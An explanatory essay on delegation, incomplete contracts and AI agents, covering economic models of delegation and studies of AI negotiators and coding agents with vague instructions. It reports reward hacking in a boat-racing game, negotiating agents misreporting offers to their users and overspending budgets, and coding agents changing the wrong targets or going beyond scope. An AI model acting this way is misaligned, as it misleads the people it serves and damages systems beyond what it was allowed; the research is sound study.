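The servant reaches the 80-pence limit whenever the ideal spending is above 60 pence. In those cases the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 pence to £1, so it averages 80 pence. That is the amount the housekeeper would choose if she knew only that he had reached the limit. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the same condition for a more general model. The limit also never makes an error worse, because the servant would always overspend by 20 pence without it, and under it he is never more than 20 pence above or below the ideal.

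| Bias *b* | Best limit | Loss with fixed order | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If the housekeeper had to choose between a fixed order and full discretion, she should give the fixed order once the servant's bias passes about 29 pence. If she can limit his spending, his knowledge of the market remains useful until his bias reaches 50 pence. Beyond that, she should tell him to spend 50 pence.

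The derivation gives the best limit but does not show that a limit is better than other kinds of rule, such as forbidding some middle amounts or drawing lots. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no such rule does better in this model. Alonso and Matouschek studied a wider range of situations in *Optimal delegation* (2008) and found that it is best to let the executor choose freely within a continuous range when his preferences are close enough to the author's.

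But the housekeeper needs to know the size of the bias. If she thinks the servant wants to overspend by 40 pence when he really wants to overspend by 20, she will set the limit at 60 pence. Her loss is then 0.040, the same as with no limit, so an author who thinks the bias is twice its real size gains nothing by setting a limit.

### Misreading is a different problem from bias

Now suppose the servant can misread the market, so that his estimate of *t* contains an independent error with mean zero and variance *s*². The housekeeper has given him full discretion, and he acts as though the estimate were exact. He therefore spends *t* + *b* plus the error. Because the error averages zero, her average loss is *b*² + *s*².

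With a bias of 0.2 and *s* = 0.25, the loss from full discretion is 0.040 + 0.0625 = 0.1025. This is worse than the 0.083 from ordering him to spend 50 pence whatever he sees. With the same bias, full discretion is worse than the fixed order once *s* exceeds about 0.21.

Misreading and bias both give the housekeeper a reason to allow less discretion, but they call for different remedies, and she may not be able to tell which is present by looking at a single joint of meat. If she removes the bias completely, perhaps by giving the leftovers to someone else, the loss falls to 0.0625. If she instead halves the typical misreading from 0.25 to 0.125, perhaps by teaching him to recognise good meat, the loss falls to 0.056. With these numbers, halving the misreading reduces the loss more than removing the bias does.

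A spending limit works for a servant who likes leftovers, because his bias only ever leads him to spend too much. An honest servant who misreads the market will spend too little as often as too much, so he would need a minimum as well as a maximum. Explaining the employer's wishes again helps a servant who has misunderstood them, but it won't change what a servant does if he already knows exactly what she wants and prefers the leftovers.

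The servant can also reduce the loss if he knows how unreliable his estimates are. Suppose he starts at 50 pence, moves only four-sevenths of the way towards his estimate, and then adds his usual 20 pence. The loss falls to 0.076, and discretion is again better than the fixed order. So how much freedom to give an executor depends partly on whether he knows how unreliable his estimates are. Surrogates who are overconfident about patients' wishes would allow too little for their own errors.

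### Getting the executor to find out

An executor may also have to investigate before he knows anything about the situation. In the case Ball and Gao studied, he chooses how hard to investigate, and the author sees neither his effort nor whether he learned anything. She therefore wants rules that restrain his bias and also give him a reason to investigate.

They found that when the bias is small enough, the best rules combine a cap with a gap. The cap forbids very high decisions, like the housekeeper's spending limit. The gap forbids the decision the executor would make if he had learned nothing, along with those close to it. For example, a manager who has to rate her staff from 1 to 5 can avoid the work by giving everyone a 3. If the company forbids 3s, she has to find out who deserves a 2 and who deserves a 4, but an average employee can no longer get the right rating.

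Ball and Gao also found that for some costs of investigation, an author does better with a slightly biased executor than with one who shares her preferences. When the two have different safe choices, she can rule out his at less cost to herself. (Authors may also want an executor with different aims when other people will react to what he does.)

Supervision can discourage an executor from gathering information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an author has the right to overrule the executor. If she also has the information to do so, he has less reason to study the problem, since she may ignore his conclusion. She may get better work from him by staying uninformed, because he then knows she won't interfere.

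### Are AI objectives incomplete contracts?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these ideas apply to AI. In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function that scores the AI system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to collect points by circling the targets, without finishing the race.

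Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of everything, and each refinement takes engineering time. Known training methods can't achieve some goals, much as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers may also release a system with a rough reward function and plan to improve it once they have seen what happens. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. The flawed tests in the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited lend some support to this conclusion.

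"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" mainly examines why human contracts work as well as they do. It uses an example from earlier research on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks over one in its path. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Courts and customs add unwritten terms to every contract, and both sides know this when they sign.

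Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming these norms into the robot would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right behaviour varies too much. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the people waiting for the equipment. They think the robot instead needs to be able to predict what the community would condemn in each situation, and to count that condemnation against an action.

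### What an AI model has in place of courts and norms

Today's language models have much of the shared understanding that the robot lacked, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model controlling the robot would very likely know that people want their vases intact. The larger models that Choi and his co-authors tested also knew what a user asking for "some gold rings" wanted.

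But some of those models still handed over a single ring. Fear of dismissal makes a human worker act on what she knows about other people's wishes, but a model may have that knowledge with nothing to make it act on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were right to treat predicting condemnation and avoiding it as separate problems, and progress since 2018 is easier to see in prediction.

Models also capture some norms better than others. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region where alcohol is forbidden. They report that existing models predominantly reflect Western values, and that a model trained mostly on text from before the Covid pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional. They add that people learn norms from facial expressions and gestures, which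 are missing from text exchanges with a model. Some models now process images and speech, but an AI agent working alone overnight still has no colleague present to show disapproval.

Penalties are harder to carry over, because nobody can fine a model or hurt it with a bad reference. A customer may be able to sue the company that deployed it, which gives the company a reason to improve later versions but doesn't undo the harm. The nearest equivalent to a worker's conscience comes from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that count it against an action if they predict people would judge it wrongful. Stanczak and colleagues describe a related method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. This may give the model better habits, but the list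 is also incomplete, and the model has to interpret it.

An AI agent in the middle of a task also has no court to fill a gap in its instructions. People rarely go to court over a vase, but both sides can predict roughly what a judge would decide, so the possibility of a lawsuit affects how they behave. The closest method to a court that Stanczak and colleagues discuss is debate, in which models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the best-supported one. Debate decides a particular question, but it does not by itself create a body of past decisions that users and models can consult.

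### Where the analogy fails

A worker has her own aims before she is hired, so her contract has to give her a reason to serve her employer's. An AI model gets its aims, or whatever resembles them, from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but argue that a conflict of interest can still arise when a system learns from a reward function that differs from what people want.

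The reply is fair, but the difference still affects what developers can do. In the delegation model, the housekeeper takes the servant's bias as given and limits the harm. Developers can try to train the bias away, which would be better than limiting it, but they don't know how large it is, and the training signal they would use may be misspecified too. Economists sometimes solve the problem for human executors by "selling the firm" to them, so that they keep all the profits from their decisions. The equivalent for an AI model would be to give it the full set of human values as its objective, but nobody knows how to write those down.

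Stanczak and colleagues define a contract as an action together with a reward function. On their account, a model implicitly accepts the contract if training makes it produce the desired output and rejects it if training fails. But a model that fails to learn something hasn't turned down an offer, and it can't ask for better terms. A worker's contract also promises her something for future work, whereas a deployed model need not receive any reward while it works, since earlier rewards have already shaped its behavior. Someone who gives such a model a task is therefore more like a housekeeper giving orders to a servant trained by another household than like an employer drafting a contract.

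The results about limits depend less on the analogy. If a user gives an AI agent a payment card that stops working at £50, the agent cannot spend £60, regardless of what it has understood or what goals it was trained to pursue. This works like the housekeeper's limit, except that the agent can't get around it by persuading a seller to give it credit. But the limit controls only the total. The agent can still spend £40 on the wrong thing, and preventing that requires either a better instruction or an agent that understands more of what the user wants.

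Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally. It suggests an agreement between two clearly defined parties, but the people affected by an AI model often disagree about what it should do, and a small group of designers usually decides. They want communities of users to help set and revise a model's objectives, and they see gaps in those objectives as an opportunity to involve these communities. This could make the objectives fairer, but it would not make it easier to tell whether a model had followed them faithfully, because people who agree on the wording may each have wanted something different from it.

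## What changes when other players respond to the instructions?

When someone carrying out instructions deals with people who have their own aims, the result also depends on how those people respond, which may depend on what they know or guess about the instructions. Suppose a housekeeper lets her servant spend up to 80 pence on meat. If the butcher overhears this, he can ask 80 pence for a joint he would have sold for 60, so the limit was sensible only while nobody outside the household knew about it.

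### Deciding in advance or move by move

Game theorists call a plan that specifies a response to every move the other players could make a strategy. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A strategy for the second player is a list of the offers he will accept, and he could write it before the first player proposes anything.

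Experimenters often ask people for such lists because they provide more data. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game that 66 pairs played. The second player had a choice only if the first player passed the decision on, and only five first players did. By asking every second player for a plan, the researchers got 66 decisions instead of five.

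In standard game theory, people should make the same choices whether they plan them in advance or wait for their turn. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. In these experiments the person who writes the plan is also the one who would otherwise decide, so any difference comes from deciding beforehand rather than from someone else misreading the plan or putting their own interests first.

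The clearest differences appeared in games where people could punish another player, either by paying to reduce that player's earnings or by rejecting an offer.

| Decision | Planned in advance | Made at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Punish an unfavourable move that followed a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Punish an unfavourable move that followed an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Punish a selfish move when punishing was cheap | 0% | 42% |
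| Reject an unequal split | 30% | 44% |
| Reject an offer of 3 out of 10 | about 50% | almost 90% |

In all five studies that measured punishment or rejection, people punished or rejected more when they decided in the moment than when they planned their response in advance. Chance alone would produce this result only about 3 percent of the time. People may also be more generous in the moment, though most studies of generosity other than one trust game found no difference. In that game, people returned 12.6 units on average to a player who had trusted them with money, but only 7.4 when they had to plan their response.

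People usually kept to their plans when they had a chance to change them. In an experiment on insurance, only two of 63 people made a change. In another trust game, 12 of 80 did, half of them to give more and half to give less. The participants in a third experiment were less consistent. Among those who had been recommended a strategy of withdrawing cooperation in response to selfish behaviour, 8 of 30 actual choices broke the submitted plan. Typically, they had planned to be strict and then relented.

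An experiment that finds no difference may simply have been too small to detect one. The experimenter also gave participants a list of every move the other player could make, which most authors don't have. The results therefore show the effect of deciding early when the author knows every possible move. That effect seems small except when other people's behaviour provokes a strong reaction.

It is also unclear which decision reflects what the person really wants. Someone who plans to accept $2 and then angrily rejects it has lost $2, and may later wish that a servant had carried out the original plan.

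In these experiments, the first player did not see the second player's list. If he had seen a binding list that rejected everything below $5, his best move would have been to offer $5, even if the second player would actually have accepted $2. An author can therefore gain by giving instructions that she would not want to follow herself.

### Instructions that misstate the author's aims

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in a 1956 essay on bargaining that if an agent has visible orders he has no authority to change, the other side can't get a better offer by pressuring him. An author can also appoint an agent whose interests differ from hers. Schelling's example was a motorist's insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more believably than the motorist can because it has to protect its reputation for future claims.

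John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied this idea to firms whose owners hire managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each manager chooses how much to produce based on how much he expects the other to produce.

1. If a manager treats the unit cost as *c*₁ and expects his rival to produce *q*₂, his best quantity is *q*₁ = (100 − *c*₁ − *q*₂)/2.
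2. The rival reasons in the same way with cost *c*₂. Solving the two equations together gives *q*₁ = (100 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂)/3.
3. With honest instructions, both managers treat the cost as 10. Each produces 30, the price is 40, and each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900.
4. Now one owner tells her manager to treat the cost as *s* lower than it is. He produces 30 + 2*s*/3, the rival produces 30 − *s*/3, and the price is 40 − *s*/3.
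5. The owner's real profit is (30 − *s*/3)(30 + 2*s*/3) = 900 + 10*s* − 2*s*²/9. This is highest when *s* = 22.5.
6. Her manager then produces 45 and the rival 22.5, at a price of 32.5. She earns 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5, and the rival earns 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25.

The owner can pay her manager according to profit plus a bonus of 22.5 for every unit sold, which has the same effect on his choices as deceiving him about costs. The rival knows that a manager with this bonus will produce a lot whatever happens, so the rival's best response is to produce less.

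But the rival's owner can do the same. If one owner understates her manager's cost by *s*₂, the other's best reply is to understate by *s*₁ = (90 − *s*₂)/4. Each owner's choice is the best reply to the other's when both understate the cost by 18. Each firm then produces 36, the price falls to 28, and each earns 18 × 36 = 648.

| First owner's instruction | Rival treats cost as 10 | Rival treats cost as 18 lower |
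|---|---|---|
| Treat cost as 10 | 900 for each | 576 for the first, 1,008 for the rival |
| Treat cost as 18 lower | 1,008 for the first, 576 for the rival | 648 for each |

An owner earns more by misstating the cost, whichever of these two instructions the rival gives. But when both owners misstate it, each earns 252 less than if both had been honest. Their customers benefit because they pay 28 instead of 40. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) make a similar argument about people who design AI agents to act for them. They model this design as a game whose equilibria can be bad for everyone, and propose mediation to improve the outcome.

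The strategy fails if the rival cannot observe the instruction. Suppose the owner secretly tells her manager to treat the cost as 22.5 lower than it is. The rival still expects honest instructions and produces 30. The manager produces 41.25, the price drops to 28.75, and the owner earns about 773, less than the 900 she would have earned by telling the manager the truth.

She must also be unable to change the instruction in secret. Once the rival has cut production to 22.5, she would like to privately tell her manager to maximise real profit. He would then produce 33.75, and she would earn about 1,139. A rival who suspects this has no reason to cut production. The instructions people give to AI agents are often private and easy to edit, so they are poorly suited to this purpose unless someone else can verify them and prevent changes.

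Misstating costs can sometimes help the other firm. Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. In that case, an owner gains by making her manager treat costs as higher than they are. The manager charges more, the rival responds by charging more too, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense.

These owners pay to create a bias in their managers, whereas in the delegation model a servant's bias only costs the housekeeper money. A manager who follows an instruction to pursue sales as well as profit is faithful to his owner, even though she does not value sales. Anyone who inferred her aims from her instructions alone would wrongly conclude that she cared about both.

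### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

The owners in the duopoly need to predict how the managers will play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer looked for instructions that don't require such predictions. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if the people giving the instructions can be sure of the improvement without knowing how their representatives will play.

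Suppose servants from two households reach the last good joint of meat at the same time. Each can insist or give way. If both insist, they fight, and if both give way, they share it. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to the two households.

| | Second servant insists | Second servant gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First servant insists | −5 for each | 2 for the first, 0 for the second |
| First servant gives way | 0 for the first, 2 for the second | 1 for each |

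To prevent fights, the housekeepers could agree that if both servants insist, both must go home without meat. This would reduce each household's loss from 5 to 1. But servants who know this have less reason to give way. In one equilibrium of the original game, each servant insists a sixth of the time, and the average result for each household is 0.83. In the corresponding equilibrium under the new rule, each servant insists half the time and the average falls to 0.50, so both households are worse off even though each conflict does less harm.

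Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach would also instruct each servant to treat going home empty-handed as though it were as bad as a fight. The servants then face the same decision as before, so they insist just as often. Whenever they would have fought, each household now loses 1 instead of 5, and all other outcomes stay the same. If each servant insists a sixth of the time, each household's average payoff rises from 0.83 to 0.94, but neither household can be made worse off by the agreement however often the servants insist.

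For this to work, the servants must behave the same way in two situations with the same structure. A computer program can probably do this more reliably than an angry man. Each housekeeper must also be able to check the other's instructions. If one secretly tells her servant that going home is not so bad, and the other servant still insists only a sixth of the time, her servant can insist every time and bring back 1.50 on average.

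The method doesn't make the result fair, either. A household whose servant always gives way to a pushy rival will still get nothing. There may also be several safe improvements, and the two housekeepers may prefer different ones.

### The same goal, written by different people

Vickers, Fershtman and Judd assumed that owners can make managers pursue exactly the objective they choose. Experiments with AI negotiators test whether ordinary people can do anything similar with a prompt. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between benefited both, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide.

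Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and another for a seller. Before submitting their prompts, they saw examples of good and bad ones and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. They earned a bonus based on how much their agents gained in the two roles, so everyone had the same goal, and the researchers did not expect differences in taste or risk tolerance to affect the results.

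Some variation was inevitable, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But the results also depended on who wrote the prompt. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. Embeddings of the prompts, which represent a text as a list of numbers, explained 63 percent, but that figure may be too high because a long list of numbers can also fit chance patterns. Using better models made little difference.

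Imas and his co-authors also had people negotiate with each other over the same car. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), results were if anything more spread out when AI agents negotiated, even though the agents were built on the same model. Gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Someone who bargains well in person may therefore write a poor prompt for an agent.

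Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. In this experiment, though, one side's gain was largely the other's loss. At a price of $21,000, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer $1,000, while at $19,000 the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer $3,000. If everyone became equally fluent, the average gain could rise only if fewer negotiations failed.

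They also use the term "specification hazard" for the problem that a user writes a prompt but cannot see what objective the agent will pursue as a result. The agent may work hard at something slightly different from what she wanted, and she can't correct that with a bonus, as an employer might with an employee.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. The design drew on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which people submitted complete strategies to play against one another. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. They sometimes got very good terms, but they more often failed to reach a deal. An agent told to demand as much as possible may do exactly what its author asked and still lose money, because the other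 agent can walk away.

### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, where AI agents bought and sold real belongings for its employees. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agents should behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

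Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify participants who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively.

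| Comparison | Estimated effect | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model: number of deals | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Stronger model selling: price of the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Stronger model buying: price of the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions: chance of selling an item | 5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive instructions when selling, allowing for the asking price | about $1 higher | 0.275 |
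| Aggressive instructions when buying: price | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

(A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

The gains from a stronger model were large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $38.

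By contrast, telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the difference. Tone may still matter, because the researchers could have missed a moderate effect with 69 participants. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent wrote its offers in character throughout.

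People represented by the weaker model mostly did not notice that they were getting worse deals. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run when they ranked them without knowing which model had represented them. That split could easily be chance. Authors tend to overestimate how well others understand them, and here they also could not know what price a better agent would have got.

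But participants cared about more than price. Someone might reasonably prefer a run in which a weaker agent overpaid by $3 for a book she wanted to one in which a stronger agent got a bargain on something else. The weaker agents did not clearly do worse when judged by the participants' own verdicts rather than by money.

One employee discovered at the exchange that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had modelled his preferences. But the agent had no information that he already owned one, and he could not intervene during the bargaining. A friend shopping for him might have known about the first snowboard, or would have asked.

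Anthropic was studying its own product, and all the participants were employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues. They were probably more enthusiastic about AI agents than most people, and less inclined to take advantage of one another. We can therefore learn little about the general public from their satisfaction, or from the 46 percent who said they would pay for such a service. The comparison between models is more reliable, because participants in the mixed runs were assigned models at random.

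Anthropic acknowledges that its result on instructions is in some tension with the work of Imas and colleagues, who found that prompts mattered a great deal and better models did not. One possible reason is that their participants wrote, tested and revised whole prompts, while Anthropic's participants only answered questions in a short interview that shaped their agents' instructions. Instructions were therefore less likely to differ much in quality from person to person in Anthropic's study. The two studies also compared different models and used different tasks.

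### Telling the agent the real budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that stronger models get better deals. Their agents, which ran on models from 2025 and earlier, negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. Every buyer agent was told to get the lowest possible price. Yet agents with large budgets gave in more readily, and those with smaller budgets got significantly bigger discounts on the same products. Some agents also spent more than their budget allowed.

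This gives a user a reason to understate her budget, just as the duopolist has a reason to misstate her costs. Unlike the duopolist's instruction, the user's can work without the other side seeing it, because it changes how hard her own agent bargains. But the agent may then turn down a price she would gladly have paid. She could avoid this by stating her real budget to an agent that keeps seeking a lower price, but these agents did not reliably do that even when told to.

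### Keeping the author involved

An author who can answer her agent's questions along the way does not have to decide everything in advance. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a complete written description of a user's preferences with agents that had to ask the user about them. The user was another AI model, which could answer questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. In 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models, the agents that could consult the user earned 13.7 percent more on average.

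Much of the benefit came from the initial conversation. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user took part in that conversation but afterwards sent only messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and it disappeared when the user sent only such messages throughout. The agents in the comparison group already had the user's preferences in writing, so the conversation may have helped partly because the user encouraged tougher bargaining. On average, agents with a user made more demanding opening offers.

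The agents also misbehaved more. In 14.3 percent of games, an agent misled or improperly pressured its own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Such behaviour towards the other side, including false claims about the state of the negotiation, roughly doubled. It was unrelated to how much the agents earned, and it persisted even when the user sent only neutral messages. An AI model judged which messages counted as misbehaviour, and the rates might differ with a real user instead of a simulated one.

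People may prefer to keep control even when they would gain more by handing it over. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, people could get advice from an AI model, have it comment on their plans, or let it act for them without a veto. They liked the adviser best, but gained most on average when they could let the model act. Groups with that option achieved about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible gain than groups without AI in an earlier study, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About half of the advantage went to people who had not used the model, because they received better offers from those who had.

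Pan and colleagues measured the largest gains in games where players only had to agree on a price or divide a sum of money, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In each negotiation, only one side had a user to consult. If both did, their advantages might cancel out, much as the two owners' misleading instructions do in the duopoly.

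## What do AI agents do with incomplete instructions?

The AI agent that bought an Anthropic employee a snowboard he already owned was working from incomplete instructions. Two groups of researchers wrote complete instructions, removed information in stages and checked what AI agents did. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how clearly an instruction identified the action and its target. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unclear goals with unclear rules. In both studies, agents asked for the missing information in fewer than half of the runs.

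### From "login-test" to "the old one"

Ji and colleagues published their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, in July 2026. It covers routine work on live software, such as deleting old files, undoing a release or silencing an alert. The researchers built 69 families of tasks from documented accidents, known security flaws and the manuals of real tools. For each family, they chose one safe action in advance and listed what the agent should change and what it must leave alone.

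They then produced 32 wordings of each task, or 2,208 instructions in total. The files, the tools and the safe action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording or from chance. The wordings varied in three respects:

- Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the instruction states the action the user wants. The vaguer levels also hint that the agent is working on a live system.
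- Target certainty, with four levels, is how precisely the instruction identifies the object. At one end it names a single object, and at the other it uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- Blast radius, with two levels, is how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The instruction places the work either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it.

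One family of tasks involves deleting stale branches, which are separate lines of work on a program's code that nobody needs any more. Suppose a project has three branches that look abandoned (login-test, search-test and payments-old), and the user wants to delete only login-test. Of the wordings below, only "the old one" comes from the benchmark, and the rest are illustrations.

1. "Delete the branch login-test from my private copy of the project." This leaves nothing important out.
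2. "Delete the old test branch from my private copy." Two branches fit, so an agent that picks one at random is right half the time.
3. "Delete the old one from my private copy." All three fit, and a random choice is right a third of the time.
4. "Sort out the old one in my private copy." The agent no longer knows whether to delete the branch, rename it or merge it into the main code.
5. "Sort out the old one in the copy the whole company uses." The gaps are the same, but a mistake now affects everybody.

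A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent had done the intended thing to the right object and nothing more. It recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done something broader than necessary, such as deleting every test branch to remove one.

### How many runs went wrong

Depending on the agent, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of "acted runs", those in which the agent did something instead of stopping, crossed at least one of these boundaries. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives the first range as a share of runs, but the detailed results confirm that it is a share of acted runs, as the introduction says.

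Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's context and runs its commands.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
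| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Which agent looks worst depends on whether overstepping is measured across all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek V4 overstepped in the most runs, but only because it hardly ever stopped. When it acted, it was as likely to be right as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. It also had the most safe successes, so a benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first.

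Whether so much activity is a good thing depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 to the user, an overstep is worth −*c*, and stopping is worth 0. DeepSeek V4 is then worth 0.368 − 0.463*c* per run, which is negative once *c* passes about 0.8. The other four agents become harmful on balance at the same value of *c* or a lower one. So on this mix of instructions, all five do more harm than good if a mistake is as bad as a success is good, and deleting the wrong database usually does far more harm than deleting the right branch does good. The mix deliberately contains many vague instructions, so a user who writes clearly would get better results.

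### Which gaps did the damage

The next table includes only runs in which the agent acted, pooled across all five agents. A run can count both as having the wrong target and as going beyond the scope.

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Went beyond the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
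| Vaguest intent | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or live system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Agents did the most damage when the target was vague. They found something nearby that seemed to fit and changed it without checking that it was what the user meant. They did better when the intent was vague, presumably because there are few things a user would want to do with, for example, an abandoned branch. Even when the instruction named the exact object, almost a third of agents went beyond its scope, although that figure includes wordings that left the intended action unclear.

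Agents acted almost as often when the instructions placed the work on a shared or live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when they placed it on a contained one (65.5 percent). Refusals rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 percent. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to what is missing from an instruction but hardly at all to how much damage a command could do.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. A user who names the exact branch and says it is on a live system has given a complete order, so an agent has little reason to stop. The danger should matter mainly when something else is unclear, and an average over all 32 wordings could hide an effect limited to those cases. The vaguer statements of intent also hinted at a live system, so danger may partly explain why the share of runs in which agents acted fell from 72.3 to 58.5 percent as intent became vaguer. But an employee who didn't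 know which database to delete would surely hesitate longer over a live one, and there is little sign in these figures that the agents did.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions in 30 percent of runs when the intent was clearest, 63 percent at the third level and 50 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, an agent can list the branches and ask which one the user means, but a very vague request gives it nothing definite to ask about. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions roughly three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it tended to describe what it would do and then stop.

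The damage also depended on what the agent was working on. For seven of the nine kinds of system in the benchmark, agents went beyond the scope in 14 to 38 percent of all runs. For systems that direct traffic to live services the figure was 60 percent, and for those that manage capacity and alerts it was 77 percent. A branch is a single object, but a rule about alerts may apply to dozens of services, so an agent that edits the rule to silence one alert can silence others. (The 77 percent comes from few tasks. The paper's list gives seven families of this kind, and its discussion of limitations mentions only three.)

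### Unclear goals and unclear rules

An agent that deletes the wrong branch has failed to do what the user asked. An agent can also do exactly what she asked in a way she would not have allowed. Huang and colleagues designed AM-Bench, published in October 2026, to measure these two failures separately. They adapted 48 tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

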